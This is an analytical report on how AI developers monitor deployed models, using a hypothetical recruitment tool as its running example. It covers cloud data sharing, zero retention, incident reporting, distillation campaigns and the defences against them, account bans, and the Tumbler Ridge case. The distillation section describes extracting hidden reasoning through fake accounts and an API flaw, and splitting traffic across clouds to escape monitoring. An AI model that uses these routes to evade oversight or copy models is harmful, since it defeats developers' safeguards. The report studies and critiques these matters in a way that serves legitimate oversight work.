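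Even with a complete log of scores, the developer could not settle the last of these. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs at each of two employers, and the model gives both sets of applicants the same scores (the figures are invented). At each employer, 100 women and 110 men score at least 6, and 10 women and 20 men score at least 8. The first employer interviews everyone who scores at least 6, which is 50% of the women and 55% of the men. The second interviews only those who score at least 8, which is 5% of the women and 10% of the men. Women are almost as likely as men to get an interview at the first employer, but only half as likely at the second. The developer cannot tell the two employers apart, because each sets its cut-off in the recruitment firm's software.

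The developer can test the model by sending it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This may reveal a bias before it harms anybody, but the test doesn't show whether managers correct the bias, ignore it or add their own.

### End users behind one API key

The recruitment firm sends all its requests under its own key, so a single account may contain the work of thousands of hiring staff. The safety identifiers that OpenAI recommends would distinguish these users, but many builders may not send any. Anthropic also lets builders choose whether to send user IDs. Its *API Safeguards Tools* advises them to store an ID with every request in their own systems either way, so that they can later find the user behind a violation.

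Identifiers work best in products that require a login. For visitors without an account, OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* suggests sending a session code instead, so someone who returns the next day will probably look like a new person. Identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's APIs unless the builder sends the same one to each. OpenAI currently has no way to unblock an identifier once it is blocked, and it relies on the builder to stop the blocked person from opening another account.

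Scrambling an email address to make the identifier gives only limited privacy, because a given method always turns the same address into the same code. Anyone with a list of addresses can scramble them all the same way and look for matches. A builder can prevent this by adding a secret value to each address before scrambling it. In the recruitment tool, the identifier belongs to the person who uploads the CVs, so it could help OpenAI find a hiring manager who misuses the model, but not an applicant whom the tool has harmed.

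### What reaches the developer from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

If the recruitment firm bought access through a cloud company, the developer might not see the requests at all. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells several developers' models through a service called Bedrock. The models run in AWS-owned accounts that their developers cannot enter. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and AWS staff may review what its classifiers flag. For OpenAI's models, apart from the open-weight ones, AWS stores only flagged traffic. It doesn't share the stored text with Anthropic or OpenAI.

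This arrangement is only a few months old. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers could use the model only if they let AWS send their requests and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would store them for 30 days and could have people review them. AWS's *Data retention* now labels the setting that allowed this "legacy" and says that turning it on no longer shares anything. An older version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* allowed AWS to give developers anonymised statistics from its classifiers. The newer version does not mention these statistics, so Anthropic may now receive less than it did before Fable 5.

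Anthropic has handed monitoring on Bedrock to AWS but still influences how much of it there is. It requires human review as a condition of access to Fable, and it decides which customers may use Claude there without data retention. A customer that has set its account to zero retention without this approval gets an error when it calls Fable 5.

Microsoft itself monitors GPT models on its Azure cloud and states that customers' prompts and the models' answers are not available to OpenAI. Anthropic operates Claude on Microsoft's platform, even when the model runs on Azure's machines. When it does, prompts and answers stay in Azure, where Anthropic can review what its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Classifier scores, identifiers and usage data go to Anthropic's own systems. The Fable and Mythos models are available only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

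On Google's cloud, both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs of Claude Fable, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's main GPT models. Google Cloud tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic's tools probably examine the logs there, which would make both statements true. For GPT models, OpenAI must approve any exemption from logging, and an approval for OpenAI's own API does not count, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

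| Model and cloud | Who stores and checks the traffic | What reaches the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, Amazon | AWS, all traffic | No requests or answers |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Amazon | Nobody stores it | No requests or answers |
| GPT models, Amazon | AWS, flagged traffic only | No requests or answers |
| Claude on Azure machines, Microsoft | Anthropic | Flagged text, classifier scores, identifiers, usage data |
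| GPT models, Microsoft | Microsoft | No requests or answers |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, Google | Google stores all traffic; both companies' tools check it | Data for abuse monitoring, probably inside Google's cloud |
| GPT Astra and Sol, Google | Google stores all traffic; both companies' tools check it | At least the results of OpenAI's tools, presumably |
| Most Gemini models, Google | Google, suspicious requests only | The same, since Google is the developer |

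Contract terms alone can prevent Google from seeing how customers use its models. Google may log requests to a Gemini 4 model with relaxed cyber safeguards and the model's answers, but by default its staff are not allowed to review those logs for customers with a Cloud Master Agreement.

An attacker could exploit these divisions by sending some requests through Bedrock and others straight to Anthropic, so that neither AWS nor Anthropic has the full sequence. Resellers cause a similar problem on a smaller scale when they mix many customers' requests under one key. OpenAI now requires resellers to get its approval, but approval alone does not let OpenAI identify which of a reseller's customers sent a request.

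### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the developer can check each request as it arrives but keeps no record of it to compare with later ones. OpenAI makes customers approved for this arrangement responsible for ensuring that their users follow its rules. The customer may keep its own logs, but the developer has to ask for them and needs a reason to ask.

Customers objected to the 30-day storage rule that Anthropic introduced in June for its strongest models. Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the terms, according to a Verge report cited in PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. In August, OpenAI previewed its system for detecting patterns without retaining customers' text, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's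 policy.

Anthropic has since relaxed the requirement. According to its *Covered Models*, eligible organisations can use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 without retention for their own internal applications until Anthropic's customer-held logging system is ready. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until the end of 2026. Classifiers still check each request, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption if someone misuses it. But for some large customers, Anthropic has for now given up the record it had called necessary. Competition probably contributed, since a bank that refuses one developer's terms can buy from another.

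### Products that combine models, and harm outside them

*The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) points out that many companies now build one product from several models and services. The recruitment firm might use one developer's model to turn each CV into a list of jobs and dates, a second developer's model to score the list, and a third to write the rejection emails. If the first model omits a year of parental leave, the second may lower the score because of the unexplained gap. The first developer sees a summary with a small omission and the second sees a reasonable answer to the data it received, so only the firm can connect the omission to the rejection.

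The harm often happens away from any computer. A rejected applicant may stay unemployed for months or take a worse job. A patient may follow bad advice from a health application and tell no one where it came from. However long a developer keeps its logs, they will not contain these events unless somebody reports them.

### Incident reports, audits and complaints

A developer's contracts could require builders to report serious harm. OpenAI already requires institutions in its biology programme to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. A wider duty would need a clear definition of harm, because a recruitment firm, for example, cannot file a report each time an applicant is disappointed. The firm might also choose not to report harm if doing so could lead to it losing access to the model or help an applicant sue.

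EU law covers part of this gap. Once the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, a company that sells such a system will have to monitor it after sale, and the organisations that use it will have to report serious incidents to that company and to the authorities. Developers of general-purpose models have comparable duties only if the Act classes their models as posing systemic risk. For other models, Meyers and colleagues find no requirement for the developer and the companies further down the chain to share information about serious incidents. If three recruitment tools built on the same model developed the same fault, the model's developer might never hear of it.

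Audits would produce evidence that the customer did not choose. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers interview questions for them. Auditors ask an organisation that uses an AI system how the organisation identifies who benefits and who is harmed, and which stakeholders it consulted. They ask its leaders who monitors the system, how they track incidents and what would make them shut it down. At an employer, an auditor could check the answers against the software's records, which might show that one manager approved 380 rejections in ten minutes, too quickly to review them properly.

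Such visits take money and staff time, and a developer with many thousands of customers could afford only a sample. The developer also has no contract with the employers, so the recruitment firm would have to include a right to audit in its own contracts with them, and some employers would refuse to sign.

Complaints come from the people who experience the harm. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes pooling individuals' reports about an AI system to find problems that no single report would prove. For example, a job applicant with a career break cannot know why she was rejected, but 200 similar reports about the same hiring tool would justify an investigation. The paper presents this as a strategy that researchers still have to develop and test.

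Pooled complaints have two weaknesses in hiring. Applicants often don't know that a model scored them, let alone which developer trained it, so employers would have to tell them. The developer also can't calculate a rate of harm from complaints alone. Two hundred reports would be alarming if the tool had assessed 1,000 people and much less so if it had assessed a million.

Shared records could combine what each company knows. Meyers and colleagues propose that industry build a system for sharing incident reports across sectors, with a standard format and protection for trade secrets and security. They think cloud platforms that host many models could be crucial to this system, although the AI Act hardly considers them. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of these platforms, were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project behind the proposal, though the think tank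 that published it says they bear no responsibility for the contents.

### What each party should collect

The main reason to plan such studies early is that, according to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), information about failures, operating conditions and exposure (how many people or decisions a system affected) may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. Developers and regulators should therefore decide before release which outcomes a later study would need to measure, and how independent researchers could analyse them.

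For the recruitment tool, an outcome study would need each applicant's score, the employer's cut-off, the final decision and a record of whether a person reviewed it. To look for discrimination, researchers would also need applicants' sex or ethnicity. Employers may not hold that data, and collecting it creates a new risk of misuse. Applicants could volunteer it to an independent researcher, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

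*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information used in post-deployment monitoring into three categories: how products integrate and use the model, how people use those products, and what impacts and incidents follow. The second category includes activity logs, feedback from users and reports of flaws from application builders. The paper says that field studies have already led developers to change their safety practices, but that better analysis of impacts will need sustained funding and cooperation between disciplines.

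Applied to the recruitment tool, the three categories suggest a division of work:

| Party | What it is best placed to collect | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which products use the model, at what volume and for what purpose; results of tests with paired CVs | Clouds and zero retention hide traffic |
| Recruitment firm | Scores, cut-offs, user complaints, how often managers override the model | Bad results may harm its business |
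| Employers | Final decisions and who reviewed them | Records may expose them to claims |
| Government | Serious incidents across firms; outcome studies that no company would fund | Needs legal powers, money and expert staff |

The developer's row is the only one the developer can fill in mostly from its own systems. It could make the other rows easier to fill in, for instance by giving each model version a stable name for the firm to record with every score. If the model changed in March and rejection rates rose in April, a researcher could then check whether the two were connected.

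### Reasons for the developer to see less

Many customers have good reasons to keep their data away from the developer. Anthropic consulted more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important, about its customer-held logs. They said they had to notify their own customers and update contracts for each additional company that held their data. Many also wanted their own staff, rather than Anthropic's, to review any flags. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that a large Dutch bank had barred Claude on Microsoft's platform because data could leave Azure for review by Anthropic.

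Outcome data is also commercially valuable. If the recruitment firm told the developer which applicants employers hired and how well those hires performed, the developer could use the data to build a better screening tool. OpenAI promises not to train its models on API data unless the customer agrees, but a firm would want the same promise for outcome reports, and a ban on using them to design a competing product.

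Wider data collection would pose the greatest risk to job applicants, who are not parties to the contracts. A developer that gathered decisions from every hiring tool on its API could end up holding records of millions of people's job applications and rejections. Hackers could steal these records, courts could order their disclosure, and the developer or a government might later find other uses for them.

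The developer could learn much of what it needs from aggregate figures. Each quarter, the recruitment firm could report how many applicants its tool scored, what share employers rejected without human review, and how selection rates differed between demographic groups, based on applicants who volunteered that information. An independent auditor would have to check the figures, since the firm has an interest in making them look good. The firm would also need to combine figures from small employers, because a rate based on three applicants could reveal what happened to one of them.

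## Copying a model through its own API

A developer also cannot see whether a customer is saving the model's answers to train another model, a technique called distillation, in which the original model is the "teacher" and the new one is the "student". A rival that does this well gets much of the teacher's ability in a model whose weights it controls. The developer's identity checks, classifiers and logs do not apply to that copy, which is why Shevlane thinks restrictions on use cannot work without controls on reproduction.

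### How a student learns from answers

The copier sends a large number of tasks through the API, stores the answers and trains the student to give similar ones. The copier can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's attempts. The student may do badly on subjects that its training examples did not cover.

A model's reasoning is the text it writes while it works through a problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes this text as a prime target for copiers because it shows how the model arrives at its answer. Developers usually hide most of it, and OpenAI shows customers only a summary.

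A copied model can lose the original's safeguards more easily than its abilities. The student model can learn to refuse harmful requests if its training examples include refusals, but the copier can leave those out. The copier also never receives the developer's classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's protections, and that the danger grows if the copier publishes the weights. This is plausible, but Anthropic infers it from how distillation works and reports no tests of the copies.

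Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and they can permit customers to do the same. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. The training method is the same with or without permission, so a single request seldom reveals whether the distillation is authorised.

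### Anthropic's figures

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. These roughly 16.6 million exchanges came from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 690 per account, which is few enough for many of the accounts to pass as ordinary customers.

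Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies got access through resellers that ran networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic said it used data attached to the requests to identify particular DeepSeek researchers and to match Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of its senior staff. It also said the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted that company's product plans. Anthropic did not publish the data, so outsiders cannot check the matches.

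The later figures are much larger. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese technology company Alibaba of a campaign between 22 April and 5 June. CyberScoop reports that the campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges from 25,000 accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The periods overlap, so adding the two totals would count some exchanges twice.

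The number of accounts fell as daily requests rose. In the first count, accounts averaged about 26 requests a day each. At the peak of the second, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of up to about 860 each. The operators may have switched to accounts with higher limits, or Anthropic may have counted accounts differently.

### The US advisory and its errors

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory published in September by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six companies of distillation: Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three from Anthropic's February report. The agencies estimate that the six extracted "billions of tokens" across millions of exchanges, and they describe distillation as the core of these companies' AI development, not a supplement to it.

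Some details in the advisory cannot be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out that August and September. The advisory also lists gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, but OpenAI published that model's weights, so Moonshot could have run it without using an API. These mistakes weaken the claim that distillation was the core of the companies' work, because that claim depends on knowing which models' answers were used to train which others, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

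China's commerce ministry said the accusations lacked a factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Critics had already attacked a related claim in July, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing US technology to build its Kimi K3 model. Researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, noted that Anthropic's Fable 5 went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new model in 15 days. These dates count against the idea that Moonshot trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. They do not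 rule out distillation, because Fable 5 had first launched in June, before Anthropic suspended it, and a company can add distilled examples late in the training of a model it has been building for months.

### OpenAI's account of July 2026

OpenAI published its own case on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that the activity began at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fitted a pattern of trying to extract hidden reasoning. By 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down, it had linked more than 15,000 users to the activity. The operators exploited a flaw in how the API handled encrypted reasoning, which OpenAI has since fixed. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into its databases.

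The campaign was small compared with those Anthropic describes. The 16,000 requests come to about four per user. They were only attempts, so OpenAI's figures don't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for naming Moonshot and told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which supports OpenAI's account of the method but doesn't help identify who used it.

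### Training on full reasoning and on summaries

Hiding the reasoning makes sense only if a copier can do less without it. OpenAI tested this in *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. The researchers had a model of about GPT-6 Astra's level do programming and defensive security work. They then trained two copies of one student model on the results, one with the full reasoning and the other with the summaries that customers see. Both copies then had a short period of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for correct answers.

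The scores below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). ExploitBench measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws, and SEC-bench Pro also tests cyber skills. The budget is how much text the student could produce while working, measured in weighted tokens.

| Test | Stage | Budget | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
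|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After | About 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | About 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | About 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |

With a large budget, the student trained on full reasoning did clearly better than the one trained on summaries, but with a small budget it did worse. Reinforcement learning raised the summary-trained student's score on SEC-bench Pro from 1.5% to 30.6%, so a copier with its own training programme can make up much of what it loses by seeing only summaries. OpenAI concludes that even records of permitted, defensive work can teach skills that carry over to attacks. It tested only one student model and plans to repeat the experiment with others.

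### Defences and their cost to honest customers

OpenAI now trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract their reasoning. Classifiers check requests and answers, including the data a model sends to outside tools. The API also ties hidden reasoning to the conversation that produced it, and discards the reasoning if someone changes an earlier part of that conversation.

In OpenAI's tests, six attacking models tried to extract reasoning and adapted their methods as they went. Their average success rate on reasoning from earlier questions was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both the model and the safeguards had changed, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

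A low success rate protects better against distillation than against a request for weapons instructions, because a copier needs thousands of successes. Collecting 10,000 pieces of reasoning would take about 18,500 attempts at a 54% success rate and 5 million at 0.2%, and 5 million attempts are much easier to notice. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also thinks technology can solve the problem. But these defences protect only the reasoning. A copier can still train on the final answers, which a developer cannot hide from paying customers.

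To find copiers who use many accounts, developers look for links between them, such as shared payment methods and similar requests sent at the same times. OpenAI bans whole networks at once. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the November post, puts the bans at thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week and describes a sharp rise over the summer. These figures are for accounts, not people, and a reseller with 20,000 fake accounts can create more. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced those it banned.

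Anthropic lists very high volume, repetitive prompts and a narrow focus as signs of distillation. The recruitment firm's traffic has all of these, because its software sends the same instruction with every CV. The firm also asks for reasons with each score, which a poor classifier could mistake for an attempt to extract hidden reasoning. Links between fake accounts are better evidence, but a developer relying on them could still close an honest customer's account if that customer shares a reseller with someone copying the model.

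Protecting the reasoning also causes problems for honest customers. Many applications shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with summaries. With GPT-6.2, this makes the API discard the later reasoning, so the model has to work the problem out again. The customer then pays more, waits longer and may get a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without rewriting it, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool.

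Anthropic announced similar defences on 12 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic estimated they cut the reasoning extracted on its own platform to between a tenth and less than a hundredth of the earlier level. The defences wrongly blocked under 0.1% of legitimate requests, and Anthropic admitted it still charged customers for requests it blocked. OpenAI gave no rate of wrongful blocks in its November post.

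O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects to any hiding of the reasoning. He argues that customers pay for that text and that it is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. If an agent is about to delete the wrong files, the company using it would want to read its reasoning first. A summary may be enough, but only if it includes the step where the agent went wrong.

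As another defence, the US agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, which would make the stolen data less useful without alerting the copier. An honest customer flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it. A recruitment firm that received subtly altered scores, for example, could pass the errors on to job applicants. Anthropic had to apologise when it secretly limited Fable 5's help with building language models.

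### Bans on training rivals

OpenAI's usage policy has covered distillation in more detail since 20 November. It forbids customers to use OpenAI's models or their outputs to help build a substitute for those models, whether by creating training data or tasks, grading answers or selecting data. The ban also applies to people who do this for someone else or train no model themselves. A separate clause forbids attempts to extract protected reasoning.

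The meaning of "substitute" is unclear. Suppose the recruitment firm uses 500,000 scored CVs it has collected to train a small scoring model, to stop paying OpenAI. The firm's model would replace OpenAI's for one task but would not compete for OpenAI's other customers. A cautious firm would ask OpenAI for permission before training the model.

The competition-law objection to such bans is that they let a supplier stop its customers from becoming competitors. OpenAI gives customers whatever rights it has in the answers, but bars the use that most threatens its business. The ban mostly restricts small companies that obey their contracts, since a network of fake accounts will ignore it. Henderson and Lemley note that US antitrust courts are wary of such conditions.

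Developers can reply that a rival who copies their models' answers avoids most of the cost of the original research, which reduces the incentive to fund it. Anyone challenging a ban on such copying would generally also have to prove that the developer has substantial market power. That is hard while several developers compete and customers can download open-weight models, but it would be easier if one company gained a large lead. Even if no developer dominated the market alone, similar bans by all the leading developers could leave a new company with few lawful sources of high-quality training data.

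The safety argument justifies a narrower ban than the investment argument. It supports forbidding customers to copy a model's cyber skills into a model without safeguards, but gives little support for forbidding them to distil a small model that only scores CVs. A developer mainly concerned with safety could license harmless distillation and require the customer to test the resulting model.

### When customers can download something similar

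Even perfect protection against distillation would leave other models available. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by some months. In July 2026, Moonshot's own evaluation placed Kimi K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models it tested, according to CyberScoop. Moonshot has a reason to overrate its model, so its admission that K3 trailed is more believable than its claim that K3 beat the rest. An overall ranking also may not show large differences between subjects. Japan's AI safety institute found that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing code to exploit software flaws, 日本時事新聞 reports.

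The value of a delay depends on what people can do in that time. If open-weight models took six months to match a new hosted model's cyber skills, the developer could let vetted security teams use the hosted model to find and repair flaws before everyone had a similar tool. Six months would help much less against a biological threat, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

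Nobody has measured how much distillation shortens the delay. Counts of exchanges show that companies collected data, but they don't measure how much the data improved the companies' models. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) warned against assuming that Chinese advances rest only on theft, because Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative. She added that some measures against distillation could make US companies less competitive. If she is right about Chinese innovation, blocking distillation would lengthen the delay but not make it permanent.

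The delay hardly matters for many ordinary rules, because older models are already good enough for the tasks those rules cover. The recruitment firm does not need the strongest model to compare a CV with a job description. If it dislikes OpenAI's rule on human review, it can switch to an open-weight model, where OpenAI cannot enforce the rule. A developer that enforces such a rule strictly may therefore lose the customer without changing how the employer treats applicants.

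## Acting on violations: warnings, bans, lawsuits and reports to authorities

A developer that finds someone breaking its rules can warn them, suspend or close their account, close other accounts that seem to belong to them, sue them, or report them to the authorities. In a serious case, it can skip the early steps. For example, OpenAI usually gives an API customer about a week to stop sending high-risk requests, but it aims to ban a ChatGPT user immediately if its staff find they were using the product to plan violence.

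### From a flag to a closed account

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and looks for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or refer the case for closer investigation. After a ban, OpenAI may close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

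ChatGPT may at first only warn a user who requests child sexual abuse material, according to EconoTimes' *ChatGPT May Warn Over CSAM Requests; Repeated Violations Could End Accounts* (2026). OpenAI may also suspend the account temporarily, or remove it permanently after repeated violations. It presumably starts with a warning because a classifier can misread a written request more easily than it can misidentify a known illegal image.

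| Step | Who decides | Main evidence | How the user can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to an API customer | Automated systems, at least at first | Repeated high-risk requests | Stop before the deadline |
| Ban | The developer's reviewers | The conversation and earlier behaviour | Appeal to the developer |
| Closing linked accounts | The developer's investigators | Shared payment methods, similar requests, timing | Appeal to the developer |
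| Civil suit | A judge | Evidence that the defendant can challenge | Defend the case, then appeal to a higher court |
| Report to police | The developer, sometimes with outside experts | The conversation and a risk assessment | OpenAI describes no way to contest it |

A ban on an API customer can affect many people who did nothing wrong. Suppose one hiring manager types threats into the recruitment firm's tool. If the firm neither sends safety identifiers nor suspends the manager, OpenAI may have to cut off the firm, and with it every employer that uses the tool.

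### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Bans do little against people who use other customers' accounts. Microsoft faced this problem with a network it calls Storm-2139, which misused the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts on its Azure cloud. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the network collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources, used them to get into AI accounts, and then sold access to others. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* says the scheme produced sexually explicit images, including intimate images of celebrities made without their consent.

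Microsoft sued in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. It filed the complaint under seal, and the court made it public in mid-January, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. The secrecy presumably kept the network from moving its operations before the court could act. In February 2025 Microsoft named four people, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as the main developers of the network's tools. The amended complaint also lists defendants whom Microsoft had not yet identified.

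Microsoft accused the network of violating the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the federal anti-hacking law), the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and federal racketeering law. The anti-hacking claim is much stronger than it would be against an ordinary customer who breaks a usage policy, because *Van Buren* protects only people with lawful access, and someone who logs in with a stolen key does not have it. The copyright claim depends on which barrier the defendants bypassed. The Copyright Office does not treat a model's safeguards as a digital lock, but a login system looks more like one.

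The court granted a temporary restraining order, a short emergency measure, and then a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case continues. eWeek's *Microsoft Cracks Down on Global Cybercrime Network Exploiting Generative AI* reports that these orders led to the seizure of a website important to the network. Microsoft was also preparing to refer the case to police in the United States and abroad. eWeek says the seizure effectively disrupted the network but does not say how much misuse stopped. Neither order decided whether Microsoft's allegations were true, and neither Microsoft nor eWeek reports a final judgment or any payment of damages.

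The lawsuit still achieved things that a ban could not. The accounts belonged to Microsoft's paying customers, so closing them would have punished the victims, and the network could have moved on to other stolen keys. A court order could reach the network's website, which Microsoft didn't control. Microsoft could also sue unknown people and name them later. Naming them exposed them to criminal investigation and made it harder for them to start again under a new alias.

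However, a Virginia court's orders are hard to enforce against someone in Iran, and few companies can afford to sue people abroad who may never pay. A developer that catches the recruitment firm skipping human review has little reason to sue. The firm has a known address and needs its account, so threatening to close the account is usually enough.

### What the law requires developers to report

US law requires online services that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes reports to police. The law does not require services to search for the material. The reporting duty is fairly easy to apply because the material is itself illegal, so a reviewer doesn't have to predict what the user will do next.

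Judging a threat of violence requires predicting whether the person will act on it, and US federal law imposes no comparable general duty to report such threats. Developers mostly decide for themselves when to report. OpenAI notifies police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. In August 2025 it said it did not refer users who might harm themselves to police, out of respect for their privacy. It may alert parents to signs of acute distress in teenagers whose accounts are linked to theirs.

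Police can also request data. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) says it discloses user data only under valid legal process or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police can make such requests when they already suspect someone, but they depend on the developer to alert them to people they have never heard of.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

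On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school, and then killed herself.

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning".

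Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated a referral and that company leaders decided against it. Accounts of that debate are now in dispute. One complaint says that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account to Canadian police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that other suits blame the company's global affairs team, which OpenAI denies. British Columbia's suit alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province bases that claim on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

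Even without any interference, OpenAI's threshold was badly suited to this case, because a test of imminence works for emergencies but can miss someone who plans slowly. The attack was eight months away, so a reviewer could have taken the conversations seriously and still concluded that nothing was imminent.

The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either, because she opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who returned, but it found this account only after her name became public. OpenAI had closed the first account without alerting anyone, and so lost track of a person whose conversations had already worried its staff.

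Nobody knows whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the shooting. According to Mother Jones, police had gone to the shooter's home in 2023 after she started a fire. They had at one point taken guns from the house and later returned them, though she used other guns in the attack. Doctors had also hospitalised her involuntarily. A report might have prompted somebody to put these facts together, or it might have made no difference.

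Outsiders could not judge OpenAI's decision while the conversations were secret. In December a California judge ordered their release, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date for unsealing as 8 December and reports that tactical advice and guidance on making weapons will stay secret. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. By its count, the chatbot refused over 1,800 of the shooter's prompts and suggested professional help over 500 times. If so, the model often did what OpenAI had trained it to do, but she also kept asking after many refusals.

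### What OpenAI and governments changed

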